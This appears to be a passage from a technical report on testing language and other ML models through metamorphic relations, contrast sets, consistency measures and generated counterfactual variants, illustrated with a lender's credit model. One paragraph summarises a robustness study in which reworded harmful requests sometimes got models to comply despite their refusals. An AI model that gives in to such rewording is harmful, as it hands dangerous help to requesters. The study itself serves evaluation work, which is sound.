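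To trace the suggestion's influence, Im and colleagues held a written response fixed and compared the probability of each next word with and without the suggestion. They then trained a small add-on to alter the model's internal activity so as to turn one set of probabilities into the other, and looked for the places where its changes mattered most. Many were at the wording of the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation, rather than at the words that carried the argument. Because the add-on might work differently from the model itself, they treated these places as candidates and tested them by copying the model's own activity there from one version of the prompt to the other. In one example, removing the suggestion's influence this way made Gemma more likely to describe the storyteller as feeling "guilt" after an apology and less likely to write "suspicious".

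## Variants whose correct answer is known in advance

A test needs an input and a way to tell whether the output is right. The input is usually easier to produce. The lender could turn its old applications into thousands of new ones in an afternoon, but the recorded outcomes would no longer apply, since nobody knows whether a customer who repaid a loan while earning £30,000 a year would have repaid it on £22,000. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of determining which output is correct. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that the problem is especially severe for language models because many of their tasks have several acceptable answers.

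Testers can often get round it by comparing two outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, gave GPT-4o a sentence stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form. The model had to reply "unknown" if the sentence did not contain the answer, and it did. When they added random spaces to the input, it replied "cirque". Extra spaces can't change the right answer, so at least one of the two replies is wrong, and a tester can tell this without knowing which. (The first was right, because the sentence covers only where glaciers form.)

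### Checking a relation between outputs

Software testers call this kind of expectation a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an implication. For a model f and inputs x₁ to xₙ:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Whenever the first relation holds between the inputs, the second should hold between the outputs. In practice, the tester edits an existing input x₁ to produce an x₂ that satisfies the first relation. In the glacier example, the first relation is "x₂ is x₁ with extra spaces" and the second is f(x₁) = f(x₂). The model violated the second relation because its outputs differed.

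When the right side is an equality, as it is here, the relation gives an invariance test. A directional test has an expected change on the right side instead, such as f(x₂) ≥ f(x₁). Suppose the lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay. An invariance test checks that changing only the applicant's gender leaves the estimate the same, as it should, and a directional test checks that raising only the income does not lower it. The lender can run both tests without knowing who would have repaid.

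The correct relation depends on the form of the output. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", which should both receive the label "positive". If the model outputs a score instead of a label, the second sentence may deserve a higher score, and an invariance test would then wrongly report an error.

Two outputs can also be related in the right way and both be wrong. A model that refuses every applicant passes both of the lender's tests. So testers still need some inputs whose correct answers they know.

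### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method in which the tester fills in a grid of tests. Each row is a capability that the task requires, such as vocabulary, negation, handling names or understanding the order of events. The columns are three types of test. Invariance tests and directional tests use the two kinds of relation, and minimum functionality tests are short, easy examples with known answers.

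The easy examples mostly come from templates. For a model that classifies opinions as positive, neutral or negative, one template is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The tester lists phrases for each blank, such as "didn't" and "can't say I" for the first, "love" and "like" for the second, and "food" and "flight" for the third. The software then generates every combination. Four negations, five verbs and ten things would give 200 sentences, all of them negative, so the tester only has to label the template once. A language model can suggest more words for the blanks.

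Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment models in November 2019. These were some of the results for Google's:

| Type of test | What the testers did | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum functionality | Negated a positive statement ("I didn't love the food.") | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Swapped one place name for another | 20.8% |
| Directional | Added a negative phrase ("You are lame."), which should not make the score more positive | 34.6% |

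The last two figures exclude small fluctuations. A changed prediction counted as an invariance failure only if the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1, and the directional test allowed the score to rise by up to 0.1. Sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" were harder still. Google's model failed on 90.4% of them, and the models from Microsoft and Amazon failed on all of them.

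This weakness would not have shown up in ordinary test data, even if a developer had checked the sentences with a negation separately. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the film-review sentences with a negation in their validation data, but they failed on 74.0% and 30.2% of template sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Presumably the other words in a real review usually indicate the right answer, whereas in the template sentence the answer depends entirely on the negation.

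To test whether the method helps other people, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment model. The team already had its own tests for negation and added new ones whenever customers reported bugs. It still thought of about 30 new tests and had time to run about 20, which exposed many bugs it hadn't known about.

In a second study, eighteen practitioners spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. A third of them, the control group, had no guidance, a third had the list of capabilities, and a third had both the list and the template tools.

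| Average per participant | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Bugs rated worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The participants with both tools found almost three times as many bugs as those with neither, and most of the gain came with the list alone. Being told what to test seems to have helped more than being able to generate examples in bulk, though with six people in each group, the gap between 5.5 and 6.2 means little. The participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a new user's ratings gave nearly identical totals. To save time, all participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the experiment provides no evidence about invariance or directional tests.

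### Edits that should change the answer

A program can easily make edits that should leave the answer alone, such as adding spaces or swapping names. Edits that should reverse the answer are harder to automate, because choosing them often takes the ability that the test is meant to measure. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend writing contrast sets by hand.

They explain the purpose with a picture in which every possible input is a dot on a sheet of paper, coloured by its correct label, and a winding boundary separates the two colours. If the data has systematic gaps, a straight line may separate the collected dots. A model that learns this line scores well on test dots from the same source, and filling every gap would take too many dots. But a tester can pick one test dot and label a few others very close to it, including some on the far side of the true boundary. If the model's line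 leaves them all on the same side, the line is wrong near that dot.

More formally, a contrast set around an input x is a sample from the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the correct label of x′ and d measures how far apart two inputs are. The sample usually favours inputs whose label differs from that of x. Nobody has a good formula for the distance between two sentences, so Gardner and colleagues rely on experts to judge which edits are small.

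"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" recommends that the people who built a dataset also write its contrast sets. These experts first list the skills the dataset should test, then edit examples from the test set to target those skills. In DROP, a dataset of questions about passages, they changed "shortest" to "longest", or altered dates to reverse the order of two events. They did not look at a model's answers while editing, since that would tailor the set to one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes each, so a thousand examples would take about 17 to 50 hours.

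Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The table below shows six of them. Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model answers every member correctly, including the original. The other two columns use each dataset's standard score, so comparisons across rows mean little.

| Dataset | Original test score | Contrast set score | Consistency |
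| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (counting, arithmetic and ordering) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0% |
| UD English (sentence structure) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3% |
| ROPES (applying a described cause to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6% |
| IMDb (opinions in film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM (support for or opposition to a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8% |

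On the other four datasets the score fell by 10 to 15 points. To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, Gardner and colleagues took the test themselves on four datasets, answering only examples that someone else had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM and 3.0 on ROPES, much less than the models' did. On Quoref, where the task is to work out whom a passage refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so some of that drop probably reflects harder or noisier questions.

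The sentence-structure result shows how a contrast set can reveal a specific fault. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser almost never changed its analysis when the words after "with" changed. It seems to have learned whether "with" usually goes with "demanded" or with "talks", and to have ignored the rest of the phrase.

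### The opposite of a classic adversarial example

Researchers traditionally use "adversarial example" more narrowly than "adversarial input", to mean an input with a small change that should not affect the answer but does change the model's answer, such as a picture altered slightly to flip a classifier's label. The model is too sensitive to an irrelevant change. A contrast set instead changes the input so that the correct answer changes, and tests whether the model's answer changes with it. A model that fails by repeating its first answer is not sensitive enough to the change.

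| | The model's answer stays the same | The model's answer changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The correct answer stays the same | Right, if the first answer was right | Too sensitive |
| The correct answer changes | Not sensitive enough | Right, if both answers are right |

A lender that ran only invariance tests could make its model look better by making it less sensitive to everything. For example, a model that refuses every applicant would pass every invariance test. If an experienced loan officer wrote 100 pairs of applications, each with one that the lender should approve and a near-copy that it should refuse, the same model would get half of the applications right. Its consistency would be zero, because it would never get both applications in a pair right.

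### How much consistency a given accuracy implies

A model's consistency depends partly on its accuracy, so the two are hard to compare directly. Suppose a model answers 160 of the 200 applications correctly, an accuracy of 80%.

- If the mistakes fall two to a pair, they spoil only 20 pairs. The model gets both members right in the other 80, so its consistency is 80%.
- If every mistake falls in a different pair, they spoil 40 pairs, and its consistency is 60%.
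- If a mistake on one member of a pair says nothing about the other, the chance of getting both right is 0.8 × 0.8, so its consistency should be about 64%.

A model with 80% accuracy on pairs must have a consistency between 60% and 80%. This range shifts with accuracy, so a more accurate model can have a higher consistency just because it makes fewer mistakes.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose a measure that corrects for this, which they call relative consistency. Take n pairs and a correct answers, and treat every way of distributing those answers among the 2n inputs as equally likely. The probability that exactly c pairs are fully correct is then

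P(c | a) = C(n, c) · C(n − c, a − 2c) · 2ᵃ⁻²ᶜ / C(2n, a)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The first factor chooses the fully correct pairs. The second chooses which of the remaining pairs contain the leftover correct answers, one each. Each of those pairs could have either member right, which gives the power of 2, and the denominator counts every possible distribution. Relative consistency is the probability, under this formula, of a consistency no higher than the one observed.

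Under the formula, the model with 80% accuracy has about a 98% probability of a consistency between 61% and 67%. A consistency of 62% is therefore on the low side for its accuracy (a relative consistency of 19%), while 67% is very high (a relative consistency of 98%), although the two figures are only five points apart.

Johnson and Marasović recalculated some of the contrast-set results. The sentence parser and the ROPES model have nearly the same consistency (17.3% and 17.6%) but very different relative consistency (close to zero and 97.8%). The parser got an average of 55.3% of the examples right, so independent mistakes would have given it a consistency of about 31%. It often got exactly one member of a pair right, as one would expect of a model that gives both members the same analysis. The ROPES model got only 40.1% right, so independent mistakes would have given it a consistency of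 16%.

The ROPES model's consistency was less than two points above what chance would give. Its relative consistency is high mainly because the contrast sets contain 974 pairs, enough to make even a small excess unlikely to occur by chance. Like a p-value, relative consistency measures how surprising a result is, not the size of the effect. It can also reach its maximum too early to separate models that differ in consistency. Johnson and Marasović calculated it for three versions of another model, whose consistencies ranged from 52.1% to 64.7%, and got 100.0% for all three.

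The formula also assumes that every input is equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is untrue. This assumption can make a model look more coherent than it is. For example, half of the lender's pairs might be easy, so that the model always gets them right, while on the other half it gets each application right 60% of the time, independently of the other member of the pair. Its accuracy is still 80%. Its consistency is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.36, or 68%, which gives a relative consistency above 99%, although the model never relates one member of a pair to the other. Ordinary consistency is more useful for choosing a model to deploy, while relative consistency is better at picking out a model like the parser, whose mistakes fall in a suspicious pattern.

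### Thirty-six relations and half a million tests

In the largest trial of metamorphic relations on language models, Cho and colleagues (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier work on language software, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. They tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all of which are now old.

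On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. GPT-4 did so in 14% and Hermes 2 in 21%, a much smaller difference than the one between relations:

| Edit | Expected result | Share of tests violated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap two names whose relation has a direction, such as parent and child | The opposite relation | 80% |
| Remove the keywords | A different answer | 39% |
| Replace characters with random ones | The same answer | 23% |
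| Write nouns and adjectives in capitals | A stronger sentiment | 21% |
| Paraphrase the text | The same answer | 17% |
| Add spaces | The same answer | 12% |
| Chain two implications, from A to B and from B to C | The model does not judge that A contradicts C | 0% |

Some violations are false alarms rather than model failures. Cho and colleagues read more than 900 of the violations and judged that 62% were real failures. They sampled equally from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations may differ. The share of false alarms ranged from none to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

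False alarms most often came from edits that changed too much or too little. One test misspelt "capital" as "apitpul" and still required the model to answer a question about the capital of Chile. Other false alarms came from the program that compared the outputs, which could fail to recognise that two differently worded outputs both said the answer was unknown. It also had trouble when several answers were right, as with "son" and "successor" for Charles II's relation to Charles I. Cho and colleagues list swapping two names among the most effective relations, with few false alarms. But they suspect that their comparison program rejected some valid answers in that task, so the 80% may be too high.

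Chance is another cause. Cho and colleagues reran all the violations nine more times on the same inputs. Only 28% recurred in every run, and 38% appeared in half of the ten runs or fewer. A developer who tries to fix one of these violations therefore has a fair chance of not seeing it again. Cho and colleagues conclude that randomness is not a major concern, though that may be true only for estimating a total failure rate.

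Cho and colleagues had labelled datasets, so they could compare checking answers against labels with checking whether the relation held. In about 27% of tests, the model's answer to the original input was wrong but the relation held, so a tester without labels would have missed the mistake. In about 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, which suggests that the model got the edited input wrong or that the alarm was false. Checking against labels found more errors overall, but checking the relation found others without needing labels.

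A tester can always get more violations by damaging the text more, so a high violation rate doesn't necessarily make a relation good. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) therefore multiply a relation's failure rate by a measure of the edited text's similarity to the original. In their example, an edit that causes 33% of tests to fail, with a similarity of 0.87, scores 0.29, while a harsher edit that causes 68% to fail, with a similarity of 0.11, scores 0.07. They then searched for combinations of edits with high scores and low running costs on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Swapping letters for similar-looking characters and words for synonyms that fit the context did best across tasks.

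A violation also gives a developer less information than a failed test of ordinary software does. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a failed software test leads to a particular place in the code, while the cause of a violation may lie in billions of parameters. The edit narrows down what triggered the failure but doesn't show why it happened.

### Results on newer models

Later models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but their answers still depend on the wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased questions from four benchmarks of facts and mathematics for 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and six from the Qwen 3 family. They checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning and turned off random sampling. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five points. Yet for up to 23% of questions, depending on the model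 and the benchmark, the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across all the wordings. Some answers went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right, so the changes partly cancelled out in the average. (On the factual questions, the count includes changes between a wrong answer and no attempt at one.)

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, used rewrites with a fixed logical effect. Each of their 350 families has a simple question and four rewrites, such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" Most rewrites keep the answer and some reverse it, so a family combines invariance tests with something like a contrast set. They ran the tests in April 2026:

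| Model | Accuracy on the simple question | Families with all five answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Five independent answers at 98.9% accuracy would all be right about 95% of the time, so random slips alone don't explain the 60.3%. GPT-5.4-mini did much worse on some kinds of rewrite than others. It got both the simple question and the rewrite right in 98.7% of cases when the rewrite used the passive voice, but in 84.6% with a double negation and 72.4% with a contrapositive (which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining"). Negation also had some of the worst results in CheckList's grid six years earlier, though the sentences there were far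 simpler.

With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's consistency rose from 50% to 94% on nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". On the "all" and "some" questions, the model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times and was wrong every time. Overall consistency stayed the same, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed both changes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, has 136 families of four elementary problems, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It covers some of the newest models, including one from the Gemini 4 family. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their chance of getting all four problems in a family right four times each averaged 85.8%.

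That is 16 correct answers in a row. If mistakes were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would achieve this only 61% of the time, so the best models were far more consistent than their accuracy alone implies. Their mistakes are concentrated in certain problems. Across all the models tested, 73% of wrong answers were in visual perception. The 85.8% figure also combines two kinds of unreliability, since a model fails a family whether it gets one variant wrong every time or any variant wrong once.

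Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it. The problems are therefore adversarial inputs in this report's sense, and these figures don't show how often the models fail at easy tasks in general. The problems also aren't trivial for people. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original problems right, even after problems that fewer than three of four testers could solve had been removed.

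False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would still refuse harmful requests after changes in wording. They sent 1,836 altered requests to each model, and automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a refusal seemed to have turned into compliance. People who read those cases found only 19 (6.1%) in which the altered request was still harmful and the model had actually complied.

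Classifiers don't have to be terrible to produce such a result, because most flagged cases will be false alarms when the model rarely fails. The 293 false alarms are about 8% of roughly 3,700 responses, while the real failures are 0.5%. If a model failed 20% of the time, most flagged cases would be genuine at the same rate of false alarms.

### What a passed test leaves open

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model is wrong near one example, but a pass does not show that it is right there, because nobody can label every input nearby. Ribeiro and colleagues draw the same conclusion about fairness. The commercial sentiment models correctly labelled "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the models are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". When Moshood and colleagues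 find no failure that contradicts a developer's claim about a model, they record "no counterexample observed" and don't count the claim as verified.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't remove this limit. If the model passes 3,000 gender swaps, the lender still doesn't know how it responds to a change of postcode, or how it treats seasonal workers if the sample left them out. Passing also doesn't show that the decisions were correct, since the model could have wrongly refused the same people under either gender.

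## Producing variants in quantity and checking that they are valid

A loan officer could write 100 pairs of applications in an afternoon. The lender may need thousands to find out how the credit model treats irregular pay across ages, jobs and incomes, and a program or a language model will have to write most of them. These variants are useful only if they are valid, which means that each one is a plausible input, changes only what the tester intended, and has the right expected answer.

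| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What tends to go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing by hand | An example and someone who knows the task | A few close copies with known answers | It is slow, and people repeat the obvious edits |
| Rules and templates | An edit that a program can apply | Thousands of uniform edits | The edit destroys what determined the answer |
| Rewriting by a language model | A text and an instruction | Varied, mostly fluent texts | Unchanged copies, contradictions, side effects |
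| Image generation | An object and a setting | New pictures | Other parts of the scene change too |
| Changing table values | A row and a new value | Exactly the requested row | The row describes nobody who could exist |

### Rules and language models

A rule applies the same edit to every input, even where it makes no sense. In *Vision Checklist*, Du, Legastelois and colleagues (2022) cut pictures into small patches, then rotate, cover, blur or shuffle them. In one example they covered the centre of a picture and the model still gave the right label. If the object was in the centre, the model may have been relying on the background, so the right label may not be a real pass. Their templates have the tester state beforehand what share of the altered pictures should keep the original label, and somebody has to look at the pictures to check that share.

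Language models can make edits that are hard to write as rules. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built *Polyjuice* by further training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user gives it a sentence and can add one of eight codes, such as "negation" or "insert", and mark with blanks where the change should go. From "It is great for kids", it can produce "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one", and human writers easily miss the second. A filter removes rewrites to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original. Crowd workers judged that 76% to 86% of the results, depending on the dataset, were likely to come from a native speaker.

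Polyjuice doesn't supply the right answers, so people still have to label its output, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out. For pairs of sentences like those in SNLI, labelling took about 36 seconds per usable variant, compared with about two minutes to write one by hand. However, 40% to 63% of the labelled variants, depending on the task, had the same correct answer as the original. These can be used in invariance tests but not in a contrast set. If that range applied to the 36-second figure, each variant with a changed answer would take 60 to 97 seconds, a much smaller saving.

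The output of early generators also needed a lot of cleaning up. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) used Polyjuice to change references to sensitive attributes. It generated 16 candidates for each text, ranked them, and tried up to five more times if none was valid. Some results still contained the placeholder words "BLANK" or "EMPTY".

Larger models have other faults. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, asked three open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to rewrite texts in six languages so that a classifier would change its answer. They found four recurring errors:

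- Unchanged copies. The model returned the original text in 6.7% of cases on a dataset of news-like topics and 2.1% on a dataset of premises and hypotheses.
- Crude negation. The model added a "not" and left the rest alone, which often doesn't change the right answer. A sentence about an election is still about politics if the election did not take place.
- Self-contradiction. One kind of rewrite stated both that an event had happened and that it had been prohibited.
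- The wrong language. When asked for Arabic or Swahili, the models sometimes wrote English.

On the topic dataset, 73% to 92% of the direct rewrites changed the classifier's answer, depending on the model and language. Wang and colleagues note that the correct answer often stayed the same because the rewriting had not gone far enough. Researchers who study counterfactual explanations often call a rewrite "valid" if it changes the model's answer. A tester who relied on this definition would assign many of these texts the wrong expected answer.

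### Empty plates in the grass

Image generators can produce scenes that would be tedious to photograph, but they also fill in any details the tester leaves out. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested whether a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could recognise a plate in grass. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and the classifier got only 2% of the pictures right.

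The main cause was the lack of food on the plates, not the grass. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but Stable Diffusion's plates were almost all empty. Vendrow and colleagues therefore used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the generator from a set of example pictures. They learned one word for each kind of object in ImageNet and used it in place of the ordinary name. With plates that looked like ImageNet's, adding grass lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 90% to 75%. When they asked for empty plates instead, it fell to 6%. Real photographs of plates with and without food, on a table and in grass, supported the same explanation.

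They also filtered their pictures with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. They used one score to check for the object and another to check for the setting. The share of pictures that passed both checks ranged from 89.9% for "in bright sunlight" to 29.9% for pictures that had to include a person as well as the object. Crowd workers confirmed that the filter improved how well the pictures matched both the object and the setting. But a picture of an empty plate in the grass would pass, because the checks cover only the plate and the grass. To catch that error, a tester has to compare the generated pictures with the originals and look for other changes.

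A strict filter that keeps only 30% of the pictures may also remove those on which the classifier would fail, if the same pictures are difficult for both CLIP and the classifier.

### Table rows that describe nobody

Changing a value in a table has no side effects on wording or scenery. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) introduced an open-source program for making such changes with little coding. As *Towards Responsible AI* (2022) describes it, the user picks a row, looks at a counterfactual for it, and adjusts the values to see how the outcome might have differed.

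Columns depend on one another, so changing one alone can make a row impossible. Suppose the lender's tester takes a 45-year-old who has worked for the same employer for 20 years and changes only the age, to 22. The new row describes someone who started work at the age of two. No real applicant could match that row, so the model's output on it will never affect anyone.

A program that chooses the values itself can run into the same trouble. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, present DiCE, which *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) still lists as well suited to finance and healthcare. It extends the search of Wachter and colleagues from one counterfactual to several. Given a row x and a desired output y, it looks for k new rows, c₁ to cₖ, that make the following small:

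(1/k) · Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) · Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The first two terms work as they do in the original search, and the last rewards variety. For two rows a distance d apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if the rows are identical and approaches 1 as d grows.

One model predicted that an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education earned no more than $50,000. One of the counterfactuals from DiCE was a married woman with a professional degree who worked 57 hours a week and was still 22. Nearly 80% of the counterfactuals for this dataset changed the person's education. More than a third of those were impossible because they added a degree without making the person older or took a degree away.

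These rules suit explanations, where the same person must be able to change from the old row to the new one, but a tester only needs rows that describe people who could exist. A 45-year-old with a high-school education is an ordinary applicant, even if the original applicant had a master's degree, so the share of rows that are useless for testing is probably well below a third.

Feasibility constraints exclude bad rows, and they come in several kinds:

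- Fixed columns and ranges. DiCE lets the user specify which columns may change and set limits, such as a maximum income. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) also accepts limits relative to the individual, such as an income within £5,000 of the present one.
- Rules about one column. "Age never falls" is an example. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019) adds a penalty to the search when a value moves the wrong way.
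- Rules about two columns. If education rises, age must rise too.

Mothilal and colleagues applied their two rules after the search and discarded the rows that broke them. This is simple but wastes work, so *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* removes forbidden points before searching for the nearest one.

People also have to write the rules. *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (2022) took its rules from four data scientists who knew the datasets. They agreed on more than 90% of the rules on average, and the researchers kept only those on which all four agreed. Users ranked the constrained results above the unconstrained ones, but such rules still exclude only the impossible cases that the people writing them thought of.

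For the 45-year-old, a two-column rule would lower the age and shorten the employment together. The new row would be possible, but the tester couldn't tell which change had affected the output. The tester can solve this by adding a third row for a 45-year-old with two years in the job. That row and the one for a 22-year-old with two years in the job differ only in age, and both people could exist.

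### An editing pipeline from 2026

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, changed the person's gender in short biographies of attorneys and paralegals. They did this to correct a classifier rather than to analyse its errors. Their method averages the classifier's answers to the male and female versions, so that the gender in the original has little influence on the result. The method needs valid variants as much as a test does. Their proofs assume an editor that sets the chosen feature, preserves everything relevant to the answer, and writes text that could have come from the training data.

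Their pipeline has five steps:

1. Edit. Claude Opus changes every sign of the person's gender, including pronouns, titles, first names and names inside email addresses. It must leave everything else alone, even awkward phrasing, and it may declare the edit infeasible.
2. Judge. Claude Sonnet sees only the input text, the rewrite and the target, and decides whether the rewrite passes.
3. Correct. If it fails, Opus gets one chance to correct it, and Sonnet judges it again.
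4. Check automatically. A program checks that the text has changed, that its gender words match the edit, and that its length is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. It also checks that no profession word remains and that the editor has not introduced a banned substitute title.
5. Discard. Any rewrite that still fails drops out.

The first automatic check takes almost no compute and catches the unchanged copies that Wang and colleagues found. A judge model is more useful for faults that a program can't easily detect, such as one sentence contradicting another.

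Some evidence suggests that the edits worked. Matton and colleagues trained six models on data in which 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women, then tested them on data with the proportions reversed. They scored how well each model ranked paralegals above attorneys, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. In one training set-up, the models scored 0.271 on average because they followed gender. Averaging over the edited versions raised this to 0.913, so the edits must have preserved most of the information about the person's job. This score might not reveal a subtler side effect, such as smoother prose in the female versions.

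A further check compares the probabilities that the classifier, used as a language model, assigns to the two versions of each text. If one gender's version typically gets more than 80% of the combined probability, the method stops using those probabilities as weights. The imbalance could arise because the editor writes more natural text for one gender, or because of a real pattern in the training data.

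Discarding failed variants also changes what the test covers. The only paralegals in the test set are those whose biographies the editor could turn into male, female and neutral versions. A biography about years at a women's college might be impossible to convert and so be left out, although a classifier could well be biased on that kind of text. Testers should therefore count the discarded variants and read some of them.

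### How invalid variants distort the failure rate

Let v be the share of variants that are valid, f the failure rate on the valid ones, and g the rate at which the test reports failures on the invalid ones. The observed failure rate is then

v · f + (1 − v) · g

Suppose the lender generates 2,000 variants, of which 90% are valid. The model fails on 5% of the valid ones, and the test reports a failure on 80% of the invalid ones:

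| | Flagged as failures | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |
| Invalid | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 250 | 1,750 | 2,000 |

The observed failure rate is 250 out of 2,000, or 12.5%, 2.5 times the true rate of 5%. Because 64% of the flagged failures are artefacts, the developers would spend most of their time on applications that no one could submit or that have the wrong expected answer.

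Invalid variants also make improvements look smaller. If a new version of the model halves the true failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, the observed rate falls only from 12.5% to 10.25%.

Variants that are unchanged copies of the original can lower or raise the observed failure rate, depending on the test. In an invariance test, a model that always gives the same answer to the same input passes on every copy. If a tenth of the variants are copies, the observed failure rate falls from 5% to 4.5%. In a contrast set, each copy is paired with the opposite expected answer, so the test counts the model as wrong whenever it correctly repeats its first answer. If the model gets 95% of the originals right, a copy rate of 6.7% raises the observed failure rate from 5% to about 11%.

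### Auditing a sample

To correct the observed failure rate, the lender has to know how many of the failures and how many of the passes are valid variants. Reading a simple random sample is inefficient, because 200 variants would include only about nine valid failures. With so few, the true failure rate could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 9%.

It is better to draw 100 variants from the 250 failures and 100 from the 1,750 passes. In this example, the readers would find about 36 valid variants among the failures and 98 among the passes. Scaling each group back up gives about 90 valid failures out of 1,800 valid variants, a failure rate of 5%. The true rate is between about 4% and 6%, with most of the uncertainty coming from the sample of failures.

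The readers should not know which variants the model failed, since that could influence their judgement. They should judge separately whether the input could occur, whether anything else has changed, and whether the expected answer is right. Adding some untouched originals shows how often the readers reject good inputs. Vendrow and colleagues similarly mixed real ImageNet pictures into the grids they showed to crowd workers. If the readers often disagree about the expected answer, the tester should remove the disputed variants or rewrite the instructions before blaming the model.

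### One model as editor, judge and test subject

Using one model to write the variants, judge them and set the expected answers is convenient, but its misunderstandings then affect every stage. Suppose a language model treats three months without wages as unemployment. When asked to rewrite a seasonal worker's application with the same income spread over the year, it might also change "between seasons" to "formerly unemployed". It would then accept this change when judging the variant. If it also set the expected answers, it could mark its own mistaken refusal of the application as correct, and the test would not expose the failure.

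A separate judge helps to the extent that its errors differ from the editor's. Suppose 10% of the rewrites are invalid, and the judge catches nine in ten of those without rejecting any good ones. About 1% of the remaining variants are then invalid. If the judge instead makes the same error as the editor on half of the invalid rewrites, and so misses all of them, but still catches nine in ten of the other half, almost 6% of the remaining variants are invalid.

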